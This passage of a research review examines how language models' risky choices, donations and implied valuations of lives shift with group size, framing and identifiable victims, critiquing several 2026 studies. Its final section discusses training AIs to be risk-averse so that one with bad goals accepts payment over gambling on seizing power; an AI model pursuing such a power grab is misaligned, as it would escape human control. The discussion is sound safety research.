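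Their remedy, VALIGN, works on hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. One part of the method steers these numbers towards a stable set of values. Another looks for a direction in them that changes with time emphasis or vividness and removes it. If *h* is the hidden state and *u* is such a direction with length 1, the standard way to remove it is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*,

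which leaves everything in *h* except the part that points along *u*. Hwang and colleagues report that VALIGN reduced changes for every type of framing and every model, whereas existing prompts and steering methods sometimes made them worse. This doesn't fit well with the partial success of the instruction that Zhang and colleagues used, though the models and the framings were both different. Users of a closed model can't apply VALIGN anyway, since it needs access to the model's internals.

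Removing a direction could also remove something useful. The largest effect of time emphasis was on medical triage, where Llama 3.1 8B changed 79 percent of its decisions about which patient to treat first. Hwang and colleagues count these changes as errors because the underlying facts are supposed to be the same. But a description that stresses what will happen to one patient right now, and to another months from now, may reasonably suggest that the first is more urgent. A model that no longer responded to that difference would give more consistent advice but might be worse at triage. Removing a group-size effect this way would carry the same risk, because good advice sometimes depends on how many people are in danger.

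## How AI answers change when the number of people changes

A limited search of preprints and the web in late 2026 found no published experiment that gave language models the choice between a sure rescue and a gamble at several group sizes, though it could have missed one. Chandramouli and Gernand kept the number of people at 600. Nobody yet knows whether AI models would gamble less for 6,000 people than for 6, as Wang's students did when the options were worded as gains.

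The experiments closest to this question change the money at stake in a gamble, the number of people who need a donation, or the person who bears the risk.

### Larger gambles in dollars

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, kept the odds of a gamble fixed while raising its average payout from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble had an even chance of paying 50 percent more or less than its average, so the smallest paid $5 or $15. The researchers asked models to choose between each gamble and 41 different sure amounts, and asked every question 50 times. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it is indifferent between the two options. If that amount is $9 for a gamble worth $10 on average, the model gives up 10 percent of the average payout to avoid the risk.

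| Model | Given up to avoid a $10 gamble | Given up to avoid a $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B stayed within 4 percent of zero at every level. The four models in the table became more cautious as the stakes rose, as people do under gain wording when the group grows. Their choices therefore don't fit a value curve of the form *x*^*a*. With such a curve, a model would give up the same percentage at every level, for the same reason that N cancels out of the choice between a sure rescue and a gamble.

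It can be reasonable to become more cautious as the amount of money at stake grows. Economists often assume that the value of wealth to a person rises with its logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. On that assumption, someone who owns $100,000 should be almost neutral about the $10 gamble but give up about 13 percent to avoid the $10 million one, which is close to what Opus 5 and Gemini did. The prompts offered the money to the model itself, so this comparison makes sense only if the model answers as a person would. The reasoning doesn't apply to lives, because each person in a group of 6,000 has just as much to lose, however many others are at risk.

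GPT-5.6 Sol shows why a test at one size isn't enough. In a small gamble over tokens with no stated value, its switching point hardly moved when the researchers reworded the question or reversed the options, and its choices followed the average payoff almost perfectly. Nothing in those results suggested that it would become cautious about millions of dollars. A model that looks neutral in a disease problem with 600 people might likewise behave differently with 6 or 6,000.

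The researchers also wrote realistic stories, and in most of them, most models chose the option with the better average outcome. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the thirteen. When asked about a teachers' pension fund, it acknowledged that the riskier fund had the higher average return but chose the safer one because a shortfall would hurt retirees. A group-size effect could arise in the same way if a model considered orphans and a ruined town when asked about 6,000 people but not when asked about six. The models' explanations might show whether this happens, although Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones.

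In a few matched cases, cautious answers barely changed under rewording when the story included a definite consequence of the bad outcome, such as a bridge closing. Answers changed much more when the story included only a quantity and didn't specify its importance. The disease problem specifies who lives and who dies but not what happens afterward, so a model could infer different consequences for different group sizes.

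### How people respond to more victims

Much more research exists on how the number of victims affects people's sympathy and donations. Under psychophysical numbing, total concern can still rise with the number of victims, but each additional victim adds less. Compassion fade is the stronger claim that total concern falls as the number of victims grows.

The main evidence that positive feeling can weaken as more people are in danger is an experiment by Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), described in Raiyan (2026), *Narrative over Numbers*. As the number of endangered children went from one to two to eight, participants reported less positive feeling, and sensors on their faces picked up less activity in a muscle used for smiling. In other cases, people hardly react to the number at all. *Does Chat-GPT display 'Scope Insensitivity'?* describes a well-known survey in which people said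 what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds: $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

In the best-known experiment on the identifiable victim effect, participants gave more after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, than after reading statistics about food shortages affecting millions (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). Kogut and Ritov (2005) found that describing the recipients raised donations for a single child but not for a group of eight.

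These effects are small at best. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found that describing a single victim had an effect of *d* = 0.10. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. At 0.10, about 53 percent of the time, a randomly chosen donor who read about a single victim would give more than one who read statistics. Describing a group of victims had an effect close to zero.

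Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the Rokia experiment with a large sample and a preregistered plan, and found no effect on hypothetical donations. Their interval for how much of the variation the description explained was 0 to 0.3 percent. The meta-analysis's effect of 0.10 corresponds to about 0.25 percent, so the replication rules out a large effect but can't quite rule out that one. Their reanalysis of earlier work also suggested that journals had favoured positive results. If so, the true effect is probably below 0.10.

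### Sixteen models with five dollars to give

Raiyan ran ten experiments of this kind on 16 language models in March and April 2026 and collected 51,955 usable answers. In the first, the model is told that it has earned $5 for a survey and can give any whole number of dollars to the charity Save the Children. In one version, the money will go to Rokia or another described child. The other version gives statistics about millions of hungry people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. Raiyan tested each model at temperature 0 and at 0.7, which makes answers more random. The table shows results for half of the models. A positive *d* means the model gave more to the described child.

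| Model | Gift to described child | Gift after statistics | *d*, all answers | *d*, temperature 0 | *d*, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | not calculable |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
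| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

The apparently wide spread between models rests on weak evidence at both ends. Kimi K2.5 has only 35 usable answers, and 20 of them produce nearly all of its effect (at temperature 0.7, it gave $5 whenever a child was described and $3 whenever it was shown statistics). GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B each favoured the described child at one temperature and the millions at the other, but the temperatures were reversed between the two models.

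The published averages suggest that the repeated answers at temperature 0.7 may not have varied. Each model saw five versions of each description, ten times each at this temperature. The average gift of every model with a full set of answers is an exact multiple of 20 cents, which would be very unlikely if the ten answers to each version had varied freely. Assuming that all ten were the same also reproduces the exact effect sizes for GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Llama 3 70B Instruct. If so, each average at this temperature contains five independent data points instead of fifty, and GPT-5.2's one-dollar difference is of borderline significance (*p* of about .06), compared with the *p* < .001 reported for its combined answers.

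Across all models, Raiyan reports an effect of 0.22, about twice the human figure. But the averages in the appendix, which cover the same 3,726 answers, imply about 0.13. The effect also depends on the story used. In a later experiment about medical treatment, the described child received $1.00 to $1.20 more than the statistical victims, while the appendix averages for the first experiment give a difference of 17 cents. A single figure for the effect in models, or a claim that it is larger than in people, is therefore not very reliable.

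Raiyan concludes that instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes the effect stronger. The best evidence is Llama 3 70B, where *d* rises from 0.47 in the base model to 1.38 in the tuned one. But the dollar gap between the two kinds of victim hardly changed, from 86 cents in the base model ($3.11 and $2.25) to 99 cents in the tuned model ($5.00 and $4.01). *d* nearly tripled because the tuned model's answers varied much less. The smaller Llama 3 8B provides no useful evidence, because its base version often failed to follow the answer format and its tuned version gave $5 every time.

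The other conclusion, that reasoning models reverse the effect, is based on DeepSeek-R1, the only model that the study labels a reasoning model. But DeepSeek-R1 gave equal amounts at temperature 0. OpenAI also released GPT-OSS-120B as a reasoning model, and its combined result is one of the strongest in the usual direction.

### From one hungry child to three million

Another experiment sets the number of hungry children in Mali at 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3 million. The average gift was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for 3 million, a fall of about 28 percent. A logarithmic curve fits the answers better than a straight line, which is consistent with each tenfold increase having a similar effect. The effect again varied by model. Llama 3 70B's gifts fell steeply as the number rose, while those of Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3 235B did not measurably change.

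The number of victims explains only about 6 percent of the variation in gifts. It is a weak predictor of any one answer, partly because some models give far more than others whatever the question. Still, gifts at the two ends of the scale differ by about one standard deviation, so the fall is not trivial.

Part of the fall may come from how the prompts describe the victims. The prompt for one victim describes "A child named Amara, aged 6", while the prompts for larger groups name nobody. It is hard to tell whether this difference makes the effect of number look larger or smaller than it is. In a separate experiment on descriptions, adding a child's age raised the average gift by 38 cents, but adding the child's sex, name and home town as well lowered it to $3.27. Only a full life story raised it again, to $3.62.

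The instructions also affect what the result means for advice. In nine of the ten experiments, including this one, the prompt described the model as a participant in a behavioural economics study and instructed it to answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that imitates human compassion fade is therefore following its instructions. The first experiment included a question about what to advise another person, but the test of victim numbers didn't.

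Raiyan compares the answers with those of a rational donor, whose gifts should rise with the number of victims, ideally in proportion. This is the wrong standard for a gift of at most $5, because $5 buys the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or 3 million are. A donor who cares only about the good the money does could therefore give the same amount every time. Giving less to the larger crisis is harder to defend, because the same money would feed as many children there. A donor who thinks $5 could save Amara but would make no difference in a famine is confusing the share of the problem solved with the number of children fed.

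The same objection applies to what Raiyan calls "perfect quantity neglect". With full life stories, one sick child received $3.598 on average and a group of eight received $3.594. Equal gifts are sensible if $5 pays for the same quantity of medicine in both cases, but they would be a serious mistake if the model were setting the treatment budget, since treating eight children costs far more than treating one. Without descriptions, the single child received 20 cents more than the group. The life stories therefore raised gifts to the group more than they raised gifts to the single child, the opposite of what Kogut and Ritov found in people.

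Tests are more informative when the size of the problem or the benefit actually changes. *Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?* describes an informal early test that asked gpt-3.5-turbo what share of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that made each affected employee lose a day's work a week. The model gave the same answer whenever the problem affected more than 25 percent of the workforce. The insensitivity disappeared when all the questions came in one chat, presumably because the model could then compare its answers. Someone who asks for advice about only one emergency gives the model no other answers to compare.

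More recent models do better, at least outside matters of life and death. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a test in which models voted on taxes for a watershed, the area that drains into a river. Their willingness to pay almost never fell when the tax would deliver more of the benefit. But when the test compared a larger area with a smaller one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued a whole region less than a watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra made no such error.

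How much a model donates doesn't show how it would choose between a sure rescue and a gamble. Raiyan varied how many people were in need, but the gift helped about the same number each time, whereas in the disease problem the number saved grows with the group. A donation also doesn't involve odds, so a model that gives less as a famine grows could still recommend the same option for 6 people as for 6,000.

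### Instructions to think step by step

Some developers add instructions to a prompt to make a model reason more carefully. Raiyan tested three, with opposite results:

| Added instruction | Gift to described child | Gift after statistics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 |
| Think step by step about the situation and the donation's impact | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 |
| Think step by step about how the victims feel | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 |
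| Think step by step about lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 |

The ordinary step-by-step instruction more than doubled the described child's advantage over the statistical victims. The utilitarian instruction, about lives per dollar, removed that advantage, mainly by raising gifts to those victims. Raiyan suggests that a model's sympathy grows during ordinary step-by-step reasoning as it writes one sympathetic sentence after another, but hasn't yet checked this against the models' written reasoning.

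The layout of the prompt makes the explanation doubtful. The required format, which came right after the instruction to think, begins with the donation and ends with a brief explanation. A conversational model that followed the format exactly would have named its amount before writing any reasoning, so the different results may come from the wording of the instructions and not from reasoning. The utilitarian instruction also tells the model what to value, so its success doesn't show that careful thought makes models impartial. In the disease problem, the same instruction would leave the options tied.

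Teaching the models about the identifiable victim effect didn't remove it. Their gifts to the described child stayed the same, and their gifts to the statistical victims fell by 18 cents. Raiyan treats this as a close match to Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's experiment with people, but in that experiment the lesson lowered gifts to the described child instead.

Showing both causes together didn't remove the preference for Rokia either, although Raiyan lists it among the remedies that work. When models could split the $5, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the general fund $1.28, and kept the rest. That $1.19 difference is much larger than the 16-cent difference when models saw the causes separately.

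### Taking a risk for a second person

In *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026) compared decisions that affect only the player with decisions that also affect a teammate, so the number of people on the player's side goes from one to two. They repeated a human experiment by Charness and Jackson (2009) using GPT-4o-mini, a small conversational model from OpenAI.

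In their game, two players each choose "Hare" or "Stag". Choosing Hare always earns 8 points. Choosing Stag earns 9 if the other player also chooses it and 1 if not. If the other player chooses Stag with probability *p*, choosing Stag earns 9*p* + (1 − *p*) points on average. This is more than 8 only when *p* is above 7/8, so Stag is the risky choice.

Playing for itself, the model chose Stag 61 percent of the time, about as often as people did. When a teammate's points also depended on the choice, the model's share rose to 76 percent, while people became more cautious and chose Stag about 44 percent of the time. DeAngelo and colleagues express this 32-percentage-point gap in relative terms, saying that models are 73.2 percent more likely than humans to take the risk for another player.

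The 15,000 decisions behind each of the model's percentages are much less independent than they look. Two copies of the model played 15 rounds together, and once both had chosen the same option, they kept choosing it. In the games with teammates, the two copies chose differently in only 2 percent of rounds. The 61 and 76 percent therefore mostly reflect how many of the 500 pairs settled on each option. With 500 pairs on each side, the 15-point difference is still too large to be chance. But choosing Stag involves little risk after both copies have chosen it for several rounds, so the difference reflects coordination more than willingness to gamble.

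The result also depended on the wording of the prompt. When neutral labels replaced "Stag" and "Hare", the model took the risk only 1 percent of the time for itself and 3 percent for a pair. The prompt could also give the model one of seven characters, such as an old person or an extrovert. With five of them, the model took fewer risks when a teammate was involved, as people do. The competitive character was the only one that took more.

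In two variations, a random program replaced the other player, which made the choice more like a gamble with fixed odds. When the program chose Stag half the time, Stag was worth 5 points on average. The model chose Stag 36 percent of the time when playing alone and 38 percent when playing for a pair, which was not a significant difference. When the program chose Stag seven times in eight, Stag and Hare were both worth exactly 8 points on average, a tie like the one in the disease problem. The model then chose Stag 74 percent of the time for itself and 88 percent for a pair. However, it wasn't told the odds and had to estimate them from earlier rounds.

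Newer models are not as bold on behalf of people. Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models gambles worth 10 tokens on average, with the tokens going to the model itself, another AI or a person. Five of the nine treated the recipients differently, and each of those was at least as cautious for a person as for anyone else. Kimi K3, for example, valued the gamble the same as a certain 9.6 tokens when playing for itself, but only 7.8 when playing for a person. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 9.1 and 8.0. When each token was worth $10 to the person, seven models were more cautious than when they played for their own tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved the same way in every case. GPT-4o-mini wasn't among the nine, and these gambles had stated odds and no second player to coordinate with, so both sets of results could be right.

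## How AI systems value lives and what that implies for gambles

Researchers have measured how much language models value different numbers of lives by asking them to choose between guaranteed outcomes, such as saving 500 people or saving 600. The resulting curve, which shows how value changes with the number of lives saved, might be used to predict whether a model finds a sure option more attractive relative to a gamble when 6 people are at risk or when 6,000 are, without testing this directly. The prediction depends heavily on the exact shape of the curve.

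### What a value curve predicts

If value follows a power curve, *v*(*n*) = *n*^*r* with *r* between 0 and 1, the group size N cancels out when the two options in the disease problem are compared. If people weight each result by its stated probability, the sure option is worth 3^(1−*r*) times as much as the gamble under gain wording, and the sure loss is 1.5^(1−*r*) times as bad as the gamble under loss wording. With *r* = 0.5, these ratios are 1.73 and 1.22.

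On the logarithmic curve, *v*(*n*) = ln(1 + *n*), both ratios rise with N:

| People at risk (N) | Gain wording: value of sure option ÷ value of gamble | Loss wording: weight of sure loss ÷ weight of gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.69 | 1.24 |
| 60 | 2.22 | 1.36 |
| 600 | 2.49 | 1.41 |
| 6,000 | 2.62 | 1.43 |

The rising ratios in the last column predict more gambling for large groups. People don't show this, so neither curve explains the human pattern.

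These ratios show which option is worth more, but not how often someone will choose it. Many statistical models of choice add random variation to each option's value, so the share of sure choices depends on the difference between the values, not their ratio. With *r* = 0.5, the sure option is worth 0.6 units more than the gamble at N = 6 and 18.9 units more at N = 6,000. If the random variation in that difference has a standard deviation of 2 units at both sizes, the share of sure choices rises from 62 percent to almost 100. The power curve can thus produce a group-size effect, unless the randomness grows in proportion to the values. For the loss wording, however, it wrongly predicts that the share of gambles rises from 57 percent to almost 100.

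If the curve were applied to the number of survivors under both wordings, its logarithmic version would correctly predict a stronger preference for the sure option in larger groups under either wording. But it would also predict no framing gap. It couldn't explain why most of Wang's students gambled for six people either, because a curve that flattens never favours a gamble over a sure option with the same average.

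### Values inferred from paired choices

The best-known attempt to measure a model's values is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which "implied state of the world" each model would prefer. The model had to answer with a single letter, A or B. The main set had 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact. The researchers asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options.

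They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the choices. In their model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)]),

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model picks the better outcome 84 percent of the time. A single set of numbers predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples were cycles.

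Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = *a* ln(N) + *b* to AI models' utilities for quantities such as lives, and the fit was often close. This curve implies very strong psychophysical numbing, because every tenfold increase in N adds the same amount, 2.3*a*. Going from 600 people saved to 6,000 adds only as much value as going from 1 to 10.

The curve has no value at zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and the gamble in the disease problem has a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Let *u*₀ stand for the missing value. The sure option is then ahead of the gamble by

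(2/3)(*a* ln N + *b* − *u*₀) − *a* ln 3.

Which option is valued more highly at a given size depends on *u*₀, which is unknown. But *u*₀ is the same at every size, so it doesn't affect how the gap between the options changes with size. From N = 6 to N = 6,000, the sure option's advantage grows by (2/3)*a* ln 1,000, or 4.6*a*, which is twice the value the curve adds for saving ten times as many people. Taken literally, the fitted curve predicts that models will recommend the sure option more often for larger groups.

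There are good reasons not to take the logarithmic curve literally. Choices between certain outcomes mainly show an order of preference, and *n* and ln *n* rank numbers of lives in the same order. But in the disease problem, someone who values lives by *n* is indifferent, while someone who values them by ln *n* takes the sure option. The spacing between fitted utilities comes from how often the model's answers vary. A model could count every life equally but distinguish 1 from 2 more reliably than 601 from 602, in which case this method might give it a logarithmic curve.

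Choices that involve gambles are better evidence about the spacing. Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its possible results. The two were closer in more capable models, as they should be if the utilities also govern risky choices. This makes the literal reading more plausible, but the published result is an average over many lotteries and doesn't show whether this holds for lives in particular. GPT-4o, which was in that study, reported indifference 98 percent of the time when Payne offered it gambles over points with equal averages and no story. A model with a logarithmic utility curve for points would have preferred the sure option.

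Framing is a further difficulty. The utility of an outcome shouldn't change when its description switches from 200 of 600 people saved to 400 dead, but in Chandramouli and Gernand's four stories, that kind of switch moved models' choices by 27 to 79 points. The terminal illness outcomes in *Utility Engineering* all describe people as saved, so at best they provide a utility curve for outcomes worded as gains.

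### Lives in different countries and religions

Mazeika and colleagues also used the curves to calculate how many lives in one group a model treats as equal to one life in another. In the most widely quoted result, GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In a similar comparison of religions, it treated roughly ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. The researchers point out that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

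These large ratios can come from fairly small differences in utility. If two countries have curves with the same slope *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference in their values of *b*. A rate of ten to one needs a difference of only 2.3*a*, which is how much utility rises when the number saved goes from 1 to 10. Because the curve is so flat, any error in the estimated utilities also produces a much larger error in the exchange rate.

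One critic reran the published code and argued that the models may have read the options as news. The models were asked which state of the world they preferred, but weren't told that choosing one group would leave the other to die. Under this reading, preferring one rescue over another needn't mean that a model values those people's lives more. For example, news that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria is simply good, while the same news from the United States suggests a possible outbreak.

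The critic then had each option state both who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and its rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

Mazeika replied that the prompts were deliberately meant to ask about the state of the world that a piece of news implies. People die of terminal illness everywhere, so news of a rescue from it doesn't imply an outbreak. Adding that the people "would otherwise die" had also had little effect on the size of the utilities. But letting models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and Mazeika accepted that models don't have one utility function for all circumstances.

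The reply addresses the malaria example but not the drop from 6.2 to 1.7. Whatever caused that drop, "ten American lives for one Japanese life" is not a fixed fact about GPT-4o, let alone about newer models. The order of the countries was more stable than the numbers, since American lives still ranked below Japanese ones in the rerun.

Another objection is that the answers could reflect a habit of picking a certain letter more than any values. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models give the same letter in both orders when they are indifferent but have to choose, much as a person with no preference might always tick the first box. In support, they report that the fitted utilities predicted other choices better when they averaged the answers over both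 orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Averaging removes the influence of position whether the model is indifferent or has a weak preference that its habit of choosing one letter overrides, so the fit should improve in either case. Making one option slightly better could distinguish the two cases. An indifferent model should switch to the improved option, while a model with a strong habit would keep giving the same letter.

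If the fitted curves did determine choices about gambles, nationality would matter in the same way as group size. Suppose ten American lives were valued the same as one Japanese life, with equal slopes and the same *u*₀ for both groups. The sure option's lead would then be the same for 6,000 Americans as for 600 Japanese. On a power curve, valuing one group at a tenth of another would multiply the values of both options by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged. A sure-or-gamble test could check this by naming different countries while keeping N fixed.

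### Whether stated preferences affect anything else

A model's answers to questions about lives would matter less if they had no connection to what the model does in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such a connection in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the paired-choice method with outcomes that were either policies or numbers of lives saved, the latter covering religions, countries and animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices the researchers had held back for checking.

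Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

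| What changed in the prompt | Side expected to do better | How often that side won |
|---|---|---|
| Promised outcome | Outcome the model had ranked highly | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best | Prompt with the urging | 76.8% |
| Description of the model's skill | "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |

The interval for the promised outcomes is 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so any benefit from a preferred outcome is small. The other rows show that the models could write better and that the judges could notice the improvement. The models also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their texts won 40.5 percent of the time against texts written with no sponsor in the prompt.

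These results count against the idea that a model does better work on tasks that serve outcomes it ranks highly, but they don't show that its rankings are irrelevant to its advice. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did tasks. Recommending an option is a kind of choice, so it resembles answering the paired questions more than writing an essay does. But the evidence about donations involves no odds, so it doesn't show whether a model would give up a certain 200 survivors for a chance of 600.

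### Ratings of feelings about money

Another way to find a value curve is to ask for it directly. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Marks and Vollberg describe the answers as translations of amounts into the language of feeling, not as evidence that models feel anything.

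When each amount came in a separate prompt, the ratings barely changed with its size. The fitted curves had the form *n*^*r*, where *n* is the amount, and *r* was between 0.01 and 0.37 for the nine models with assistant training. With an exponent of 0.2, winning ten times as much raises the rating by only 58 percent. The usual estimate for people, based on their choices, is about 0.88. Eight of the nine models also rated gains as more intense than equal losses, whereas people in the same task rated the two about equally.

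The flatness mostly disappeared when models could compare amounts. In two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, the exponents rose to between 0.34 and 0.56 when the prompt included the model's earlier ratings, and to between 0.87 and 0.98 when all the amounts appeared together. The disease problem also presents its possible outcomes together. With an exponent of 0.95, the sure option would be worth only 1.06 times as much as the gamble, compared with 2.41 times with an exponent of 0.2. If models rate lives as they rate pounds, the ratings they gave when they saw all the amounts together imply that the sure option and the gamble are nearly tied at every group size.

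The ratings did not reliably predict what the models chose. A model that followed a curve with an exponent of 0.2 would take a certain 32 pence over an even chance of £10 or nothing, although the gamble is worth £5 on average. In the actual choices, five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when its average payoff was higher and at most 10 percent of the time when it was lower. Marks and Vollberg also built a statistical model of choice from each simulated participant's own ratings. It beat the best model based on money alone only for Kimi K2.5 with its earlier answers in view, and even there it didn't beat prospect theory fitted to each participant separately.

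When the two options had the same average outcome, most models preferred the sure one, gambling between 11 and 38 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o-mini gambled more than it played safe, at 57 percent. These ties are the study's closest match to the disease problem, and the results suggest that models generally lean towards certainty. But the study didn't involve lives, and if the lean were equally strong at every group size, it would produce no group-size effect.

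### Training a model to avoid risk

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose making AI systems more cautious by training them to value each extra amount of money or computing power less than the last. In an example from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, such an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Thornley and MacAskill hope that an AI with bad goals would then accept a modest payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on seizing power.

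Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained small open models on low-stakes gambles and tested them on gambles with astronomical stakes. In these tests, Qwen3-8B chose the safer "cooperate" option about 2 percent of the time before training and about 70 percent after training on worked examples, so the caution carried over, but not dependably. The paper's conference abstract reports that the caution also carried over partially to hours of computing time, a user's money and lives saved.

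In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to be cautious using a written description of a cautious character instead of worked gambles. They put the description in the prompt of a copy of the model, then trained the model to respond as the copy did, but without the description. In Google's Gemma models, the caution transferred strongly to choices about computing time and more weakly to choices about lives saved and money for another user.

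The weaker transfer may not be a failure. The description includes the line "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", and the lives of strangers are not the model's resources. A model that applied this line correctly would not extend its caution about money to its advice on rescues.

There is a strong reason to want that separation. Both groups of researchers trained towards constant absolute risk aversion, a rule under which a person's willingness to gamble doesn't depend on what they already own. The utility of *x* dollars is −*e*^(−0.01*x*). On this rule, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. Applied to lives at the same rate, with one life in place of one dollar, it has a very large group-size effect:

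| People at risk (N) | Value of sure option ÷ value of gamble | Certain survivors worth as much as the gamble | Average survivors of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.02 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 60 | 1.21 | 16.3 | 20 |
| 600 | 2.60 | 40.4 | 200 |
| 6,000 | 3.00 | 40.5 | 2,000 |

(In the second column, saving nobody has a value of zero.) An adviser who followed this rule would be almost neutral between the certain option and the gamble with six people at risk, but with 6,000 at risk would rather save 41 for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Few people would accept that advice. The rule has this effect because its unit is fixed, so beyond a few hundred lives, further survivors add almost no value. A model might not carry the rule over so exactly, and it could equally learn a general habit of choosing whatever sounds safer.

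Training can also overshoot its target. When Dhoot and colleagues tested their larger Gemma model on gambles near the rule's indifference point, it was too cautious on every one.

Training may unintentionally make ordinary assistants somewhat more cautious. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse in economic tasks. This could partly explain why models in other experiments leaned towards the sure option.

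Whether such caution creates a group-size effect depends on its form. A model that gave up the same percentage of the average result to avoid a risk would treat 6 people and 6,000 alike. The models of Mikaelson and colleagues fell between that pattern and constant absolute risk aversion. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gave up 10 percent to avoid a $10 gamble and 24 percent to avoid a $10 million one. Under the rule in the table, those figures would have been about 1 percent and 50 percent. A developer who trains a model to be cautious about money therefore needs to check its advice on rescues at several group sizes. Under the trained rule, the sure option and the gamble are nearly equal in value when six people are at risk, so a test at that size could easily miss that the caution had carried over from money to lives, which would be disastrous with 6,000 at risk.
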